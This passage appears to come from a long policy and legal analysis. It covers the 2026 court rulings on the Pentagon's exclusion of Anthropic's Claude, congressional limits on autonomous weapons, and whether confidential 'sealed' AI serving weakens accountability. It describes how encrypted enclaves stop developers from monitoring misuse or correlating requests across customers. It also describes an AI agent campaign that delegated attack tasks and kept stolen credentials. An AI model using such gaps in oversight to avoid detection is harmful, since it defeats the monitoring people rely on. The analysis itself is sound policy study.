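Congress could narrow the disagreement by changing what is lawful. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to ensure that humans keep authority over the use of lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July.

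That month, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the senators' efforts in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* but argued that important gaps in civilian protection remained. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for strong limits in the bill. As of October 15, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

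A law of this kind would bind the department whichever company's model it used. It would also narrow every lawful-use clause without new negotiation, since a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful. It would strengthen OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons the most, because that term applies only where some rule requires human control, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statutory rule.

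## The court rulings on Anthropic's restrictions for the US military

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department reached the courts before Congress took up these limits. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its systems. The judges had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to drop its restrictions, not whether anyone had broken Anthropic's policy.

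### From negotiation to removal

In the autumn of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made things possible in surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

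Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when the two sides met on February 24, but he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic missed it, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive purchases. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company and declared that no business working with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

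Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under a 2010 law known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An analysis published by Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates the order to March 6.

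Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed one case in California on March 9. Hickey reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) that the company petitioned the D.C. Circuit the same day.

The early rulings split. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that together the rulings excluded Anthropic from Defense Department contracts but left it free to work for other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could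 use it elsewhere. The removal was not immediate, and in briefs filed that summer, government lawyers were still arguing that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### The district court's ruling of August 27

Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On March 17 he declared under oath that this was "reasonably likely". A week later, he filed a second declaration in which he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

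That left the possibility that Anthropic would hide something harmful in a future version, which the lawyers called "model poisoning". Lin found nothing to support it, since the department tests each version and decides when to install it. The department had also audited the existing technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

The finding of retaliation depended on the government's motive. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speaking on public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could then rebut this by proving that it would have imposed them anyway.

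Lin inferred the officials' motive from their own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". In the document that was supposed to assess a security risk, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years. In that time, the department granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a new agreement. The department recorded no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude also implied that the model was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was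 a danger.

On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This is strong evidence against a real fear of sabotage, because Michael had just written the memo calling the company hostile. It is less clear evidence of retaliation, because the email would also make sense if the whole problem was one contract term that the two sides could resolve by agreement. Lin concluded instead that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

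She also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds. The company had no chance to respond before the penalties, and learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

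Lin did not order the department to use Claude or accept the two restrictions. The department could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for objecting, but gave it no new way to make the military follow its policy.

### The alleged approval role

In his memo, Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he gave no basis for the accusation. The charge would be serious if it meant that the company wanted to sign off on military decisions.

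In his March 24 declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policy.

Suppose a ship's captain, attacked by a swarm of armed boats, wants Claude to choose targets faster than the crew can approve them. An absolute ban on lethal autonomous warfare would forbid this. Under the arrangement Michael described, the captain could phone Anthropic and might get permission. The offer would have made the ban more flexible, but Anthropic would have had to approve that one decision during a battle. Michael's phrase therefore probably described something real, though much narrower than his memo implied.

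Amodei's public statement of February 26 suggests that Anthropic did not want wider control over military decisions. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes those decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A developer that offers to judge exceptions by telephone may still be accused of wanting a veto. It could avoid this argument by writing the exceptions into the contract beforehand.

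### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems was a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority focused on what Anthropic had put into a model before delivery, rather than on what it could do to the model afterward, which Lin had addressed.

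Anthropic prevents Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a written constitution, whose principles include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The majority noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". It added that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

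The first point is well supported because it comes from Anthropic's own account of its training, but it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, who also train models to refuse. The evidence of refusals is weaker because the best-documented case, at the CDC, involved the commercial version of Claude. The two courts also described the episode over the operation differently, since Lin had found the record unclear about what Anthropic's question meant.

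At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had already shown interest in a broader concern about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks could apply to any frontier model.

The majority then had to fit these concerns into the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, reports that the majority disagreed because to "manipulate" can simply mean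 to control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The Act normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. The majority held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision.

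On free speech, the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which the majority relies on the order of events. The department had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. It also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted against Anthropic only after he rejected the lawful-use term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and concluded, "The nub of this dispute was contractual."

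Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her dissent argued from the Act's wording and history that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so in her view the Act did not authorise the exclusion, and she did not need to decide the free-speech question.

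Henderson also warned, as quoted by CCIA, that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable.

### Why the courts could differ

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
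| Catch-all at the end of the listed acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the section 3252 designation | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit did not have to find that Anthropic was an adversary, and the statute it applied uses the word "manipulate", which is more neutral than "subvert", the word in the statute Lin applied.

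Still, the wording did not require the majority's result. "Any person" widens who can pose a risk but does not specify what they must do to pose one. Both lists begin with sabotage and malicious functions, and a catch-all phrase usually covers things similar to the items before it, which favours Henderson's reading. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

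The best argument for the majority is practical. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A commander whose software stops working is in the same danger whatever the supplier's reasons. But that risk is a reason to buy something else, which the department could do without either statute.

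The courts were also considering different measures. Lin reviewed orders that cut Anthropic off from agencies with no defence role and told private companies to stop trading with it. Those orders are hard to explain as protection against a faulty military system. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision by one customer to keep one product out of its supply chain.

Lin also had a later record than the appeals judges, who heard argument on May 19, before the government filed the summer briefs in which it backed away from its claims about remote access.

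None of this fully explains why the courts split over free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to many of the same facts. The timing could not show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term or to its criticism, because Amodei expressed both in a single public statement. Michael's memo listed both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons. Because there was evidence of both motives, much depended on which side had the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused the exclusion.

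### Technical limits as a security risk

A supplier could enforce a purely contractual ban, like the one on Claude Gov, by building the limit into the product as a trained refusal, a locked filter or a permission that expires. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, the Defense Department can cite these features as a reason to exclude the supplier.

A developer could deliver a sealed model that stops working unless the developer renews its permission every 30 days. This would give a surveillance ban some force even on a closed network. It would also let the developer control the product and decline to allow its use, which is how the majority defined "manipulate" and "deny". Disclosing the mechanism in the contract might not help, because the majority did not require deception.

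A developer that removed every technical limit could still be excluded. The department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions, and according to Henderson's account of the majority's reasoning, a credible intention to enforce a contract could be enough for exclusion.

Usage reports could create a legal problem under another part of the definition, since the 2018 Act also lists extracting data. A hidden report would be easy to portray as a threat, but it would be difficult to make that case against a report that the customer has agreed to and can read before it leaves the network.

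Before excluding a supplier, the head of the agency must decide in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In practice this leaves officials wide discretion. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI even though OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, which gives it more continuing control than Anthropic had over a deployed Claude model. A developer therefore can't tell from the statute which safeguards the department will tolerate.

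Before delivery, a developer could reduce the uncertainty that the majority relied on by listing the kinds of request its model refuses, letting the customer test them, and promising to disclose any change in the next version. That should satisfy a customer worried about surprises, but it will not satisfy one that objects to the refusals themselves.

### How far the rulings reach

Both statutes concern federal purchasing, so the rulings don't give a bank or a hospital any new power over its suppliers. A private customer that dislikes an acceptable-use policy can negotiate or buy elsewhere, and if it signs the contract, ordinary contract law applies. The rulings don't apply to purchases by other governments either, though officials abroad may find the majority's reasoning useful.

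The 2018 Act gives its powers to the heads of US federal agencies generally, not only to the military, and Lawfare's analysis found that it could support exclusion from all federal contracts. A civilian agency would still have to identify a national security risk, which would be harder for software that summarises benefit claims than for software that helps plan military operations.

The practical effects have spread further than the legal ones. Before Lin's injunction, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the penalties. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't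 Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to drop a model than to prove that no one used it on Pentagon work. Other developers can take this lost business into account when they decide whether to insist on a restriction.

The D.C. Circuit's interpretation will be hard to avoid while it stands, because the Act bars other courts from reviewing exclusions made under it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request.

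*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

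## Whether confidential serving weakens accountability

In the California case, it helped Anthropic that it couldn't see what the military did with Claude Gov or switch it off. Developers are now building services that would also prevent them from seeing what ordinary businesses do. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so in theory even OpenAI's engineers can't read them. This protects a hospital or a bank from a careless supplier, but it could also protect customers that break the acceptable-use policy and developers that would rather not know about violations.

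Whether confidential serving weakens accountability depends mainly on what it replaces. A customer escapes some scrutiny by moving from a service where the developer can read flagged prompts to one where it can't, but not by moving from unprotected weights on its own servers, where the developer already saw nothing.

### Who can know, prove, stop and answer

Accountability for misuse involves four questions: who can know about it, who can prove it, who can stop it, and who must answer for it, for example by paying damages. The answer may not be the same for all four. A bank's managers may know that an employee misused a model but be unable to prove it because they have deleted the records.

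The table compares three ways of running a model on a customer's machines. In the "logged enclave", the developer releases the weights only to software that filters every prompt and writes it to a signed, encrypted log.

| Question | Unprotected weights | Unmonitored enclave | Logged enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can know? | Users, and administrators who read the traffic | Users; the customer, if it records prompts before they enter the enclave | Also anyone who receives the filter's alerts or can open the log |
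| Who can prove it? | The customer, with records it could have edited | The customer, with records that nothing ties to the model | Anyone who can open the log |
| Who can stop it? | The customer | The customer; the developer, if the software must renew its permission | The same, and the filter blocks what it recognises |
| Who must answer? | Mainly the user and the customer | Mainly the user and the customer | The same, but a developer that receives alerts can't so easily plead ignorance |

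Suppose the security consultancy's analyst profiles environmental activists again. If the firm holds unprotected weights, its administrators can read the prompts and discover the project. They can also delete the evidence, or retrain the model if it refuses to help.

In an unmonitored enclave, the administrators can't retrain the model, but they may also be unable to read the prompts. If so, the consultancy's compliance officer loses a source of evidence, though most of the debate is about what developers lose. The firm can fix this by recording prompts on its own network before they enter the enclave, but an outsider couldn't tell whether those records were complete.

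The logged enclave probably wouldn't block the analyst, since a filter can't determine from the text whether the activists consented. But the log would contain the prompts, the dates and the account. If an activist later complained, someone with the key could search the log for the activist's name.

### What sealed services take away

On a service that keeps records, a reviewer can open a flagged conversation and decide whether it shows an attack or an authorised security test. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, which is long enough to investigate. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. A label such as "cyber, high severity" could apply to either an attack or an authorised test.

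Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the two companies in an article on a Chinese trade news site, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thinks zero retention shifts the burden of gathering evidence to the customer rather than removing it. Like alerts that go only to the customer, this works badly when the customer itself is breaking the policy.

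Sealed services also make it harder to compare activity across customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An attacker with stolen logins at 40 companies could send five requests through each. If every company's records stayed in its own store, each monitor would see only five requests, which could pass for routine security work. Only someone who could examine all 200 together would recognise a campaign.

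Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. In announcing it, Anthropic promised detection across sessions and accounts but didn't mention comparing one customer's records with another's. OpenAI could compare the alerts it receives from different customers, but 40 vague labels would be weak evidence of a single attacker. Shiina and colleagues, who designed a log of everything that leaves an enclave, explicitly left out combining data from several users.

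The third loss is harder to fix with better engineering. A developer that can't see misuse can truthfully say it didn't know, and customers will pay for a service the developer can't see into. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

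Anthropic had made the strongest public case for keeping records, but it changed course with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that under this system neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review conversations. The automated monitor produces a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses for the customer's security team. Anthropic kept the automated scanning across requests, which it considered essential.

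### What sealed services can add

Defenders of confidential serving can answer that developers never had most of these powers when customers ran the models themselves. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts sent to Claude Gov, and Mistral can't read those of customers who install its models. Sealing such a deployment therefore takes no information away from the developer, and it stops the customer from training away refusals or removing the filter, since the weights stay encrypted unless the approved software is running.

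Tetali goes further in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, arguing that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. These technologies can support strong guardrails without routine human access, and outsiders can check them in ways that aren't possible with a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals look especially difficult. If an automated system wrongly cuts off a law firm, the firm may have to reveal its clients' secrets to regain access.

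Shiina and colleagues concede that keeping everything inside the enclave makes it hard for providers to monitor safety and diagnose failures. Their disclosure log is meant to let the necessary information out without hiding it from the user.

Their design, however, assumes that a service provider won't cheat if its users could detect it, because getting caught would destroy the users' trust. When a developer enforces an acceptable-use policy, the party that might cheat is the customer. The risk of getting caught would probably deter a bank, which answers to regulators and shareholders. It might not deter an intelligence agency, because secrecy laws protect the agency from most of the consequences.

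Confidential hardware may help an honest customer more than it exposes a dishonest one. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that cloud customers could eventually use the hardware to prove detailed facts about their work without revealing sensitive data. If a newspaper accused the consultancy of profiling a particular activist, software in an enclave could search the log for that name and sign a statement that it found nothing. The statement would be some evidence for the consultancy if the log was known to be complete, but the search would miss the activist if an analyst had used a nickname or a photograph instead.

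Human review can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari points out that per-query monitoring affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, and the law on it is less developed than the technology. Stored conversations can end up with people the developer never meant to show them to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes a copyright case brought by The New York Times in which a judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had already erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data.

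Customers that refuse to let a supplier read their prompts, such as a law firm, can download an open-weight model and run it with no filter. If such a firm chooses a sealed service with a built-in filter instead, the filter covers work that no developer would otherwise have checked. It is hard to say how many customers would make that choice, but the reaction to Anthropic's retention rule suggests that the number isn't small.

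*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the opposite criticism, that both companies offer too little privacy. It points out that even if employees can't see conversations, the companies' systems can, because a program has to decrypt the conversations to scan them. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how its scanner worked or published an independent audit. The article favours a service whose provider can't access the data at all. That would be the unmonitored enclave in the table, where the developer could enforce its policy only through the model's own refusals.

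OpenAI already makes one exception to its promise of privacy. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review and reporting, even for zero-retention customers. US law requires companies to report apparent material of this kind once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI could add a similar exception for a few other grave dangers, such as suspected work on a biological weapon. Most customers would lose very little privacy if the classifier rarely made mistakes. But when violations are rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms, as the earlier filter example showed, and each false alarm would expose an innocent customer's work.

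If a model would otherwise run from unprotected weights, the logged enclave clearly improves accountability, as long as someone other than the customer can open the log. The unmonitored enclave improves it only slightly, because it protects the safeguards but gives no one new evidence. Replacing a monitored hosted service with either kind of enclave is a real loss for accountability, mainly because no one can compare customers anymore.

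### US liability for helping someone else do wrong

If an analyst uses a model to break the law, the analyst and the employer are the obvious defendants. US law sometimes also lets victims sue a supplier for aiding and abetting, but the supplier's liability usually depends on what it knew.

The leading recent case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a terrorism statute that covers anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court held that this general awareness wasn't enough, because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and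 the platforms had treated the group's members like any other users.

Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together under this test. If a supplier's help has little connection to a particular wrong, the victim needs stronger evidence that the supplier meant to take part. A developer that sells the same sealed model to thousands of businesses resembles Twitter, because it knows only that some customers will probably misuse the model. A developer whose engineers adapted a model to help one agency track dissidents would face a much greater risk of liability, whether or not the model ran in an enclave.

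The Court left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable for providing an ordinary service in an unusual way, or for selling especially dangerous goods. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company mailed a doctor far more morphine than a medical practice could use. The quantities were enough evidence for the company to understand what was happening without reading the doctor's patient files. Similarly, if a usage report showed that a two-person firm ran millions of searches for personal information every month, the developer might find it difficult to claim that it suspected nothing.

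In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for victims of foreign governments to sue American technology suppliers. The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) belonged to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. They alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed China to identify and apprehend them because of their religious beliefs. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US courts. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

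The Court ruled for Cisco. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that courts can no longer create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the torture statute doesn't cover aiding and abetting. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports that the justices split 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8–1 on the torture statute. It says the decision essentially overturned a 2004 precedent that had left courts some room to recognise new claims.

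The ruling decided whether such lawsuits can exist, not how much Cisco knew. A foreign dissident whose government used an American AI model to track him therefore can't sue the developer for aiding and abetting under either statute, even if the developer had read every prompt. Because knowledge creates no extra risk under these two laws, a developer has one less reason to avoid monitoring, but without the threat of these suits it also has one less reason to monitor. The dissident might still try state law or the courts of another country.

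### Whether deliberate ignorance is a defence

A supplier can't always escape liability by making sure it never learns the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

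A developer that offers encryption to every customer for ordinary privacy reasons probably meets neither requirement. It has no particular belief about any one customer, and hospitals and banks have legitimate reasons to want the service. But suppose a whistleblower at the security consultancy sends the developer the project's name and several screenshots. If the developer then moves the consultancy to an unmonitored enclave and tells its support staff not to ask questions, it appears to meet both requirements.

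The file-swapping service Aimster encrypted its users' files and argued that it therefore couldn't know which songs they were copying. In a 2003 copyright case, *In re Aimster*, a federal appeals court refused to let a service that would otherwise be liable use encryption to avoid knowing what its users were doing. The court also said that providers of encrypted services aren't liable merely because some customers break the law. Aimster had practically invited infringement by using copyrighted music in its tutorial's examples. A developer with a serious acceptable-use policy would be in a much better position, and the Supreme Court's recent rulings on liability for other people's wrongs have mostly favoured suppliers.

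US export rules are stricter. Under them, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the Commerce Department tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. Its example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A developer that supplies a model abroad should be careful about giving its staff similar instructions.

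Ignorance therefore protects a supplier fairly well until the supplier receives a specific warning. An automated alert might count as one. If OpenAI received severe alerts about the same customer for six months and never asked for an explanation, a victim's lawyer would argue that it had known enough to be liable. A developer that sends all alerts to the customer and keeps none would have a better defence, although its system would do less to enforce the policy. The law thus gives developers an incentive not to keep alerts, which a contract or regulation would have to correct.

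Negligence claims don't require actual knowledge, because they concern what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done. Anthropic has publicly explained that some espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. After that statement, a developer that checks requests only one at a time can't easily argue that it never considered the danger. A victim would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to strangers harmed by its customer's deliberate act, which is often the hardest part of such a case.

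### Duties under the EU AI Act and SB 53

Some laws impose duties on companies whether or not the model's developer can read prompts. The EU AI Act places several on the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A customer that runs a model on its own servers is normally a deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | If the customer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months (EU) | Deployer | Applies to logs the customer controls |
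| Report serious incidents involving a high-risk system (EU) | Deployer, then the system's provider | Applies, and the customer is the likeliest to notice |
| Track and report serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk (EU) | Developer | Applies, but the developer relies on others for information |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | Developer | Applies once the developer discovers one |

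High-risk systems under the Act include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help police evaluate evidence. If a bank used a sealed model to score loan applicants, it would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor its performance, and tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. Police forces don't have to pass sensitive operational data to the provider. The logs must record events that help identify risks, but not necessarily the full text of every prompt.

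The bank could also have the provider's duties, because under the Act a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of that high-risk system. The model's developer might then have no provider's duty to report an incident, even though it wrote the filter.

These rules don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

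Even after those dates, the AI Act might not cover the consultancy's profiles. Its list focuses on decisions about jobs, credit, public benefits, policing and similar matters, and a private firm gathering information for an oil company doesn't clearly fit any of them. Europe's data protection law would be more useful to the activists. The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. A defence ministry's targeting system is therefore exempt, but the Act would cover the ministry's use of the same model to screen civilian job applicants.

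A sealed log could create a gap in these duties. Deployers and providers each have to keep a high-risk system's logs only to the extent that the logs are under their control. If the customer stores an encrypted log that it can't read, and the provider holds a key but not the log, each might say that the other controls it. The contract should name one of them as responsible for keeping it before the system is used.

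The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The postponement doesn't affect this duty, which has applied since August 2025. A serious incident can be a death, major damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful surveillance might qualify.

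A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, describes how a developer can look for incidents without access to prompts. It can review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and users a way to report problems. A developer can use these sources even when its model runs on an air-gapped network, but they are slow and would miss most secret misuse.

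California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much less. It requires frontier model developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

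The law's definition of such an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also includes certain cases in which someone steals or alters a model's weights and a person is hurt. Profiling a few thousand activists would fall far below these thresholds. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

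SB 53 doesn't require customers to report anything, so a customer that caused an incident on its own servers could stay silent without violating it. The developer's reporting period starts only when it discovers the incident. A developer that can't see the deployment might learn of the incident from a newspaper weeks later without having broken the law. The state must also provide a way for members of the public to report incidents, which an employee of the customer could use.

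Both laws cover models based partly on the computing power used to train them, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ansari criticises this approach because a smaller model can become more capable by doing more computation each time someone uses it. A sealed model trained below California's threshold could be very capable without creating any duty to report under SB 53.

### Custody of a sealed log

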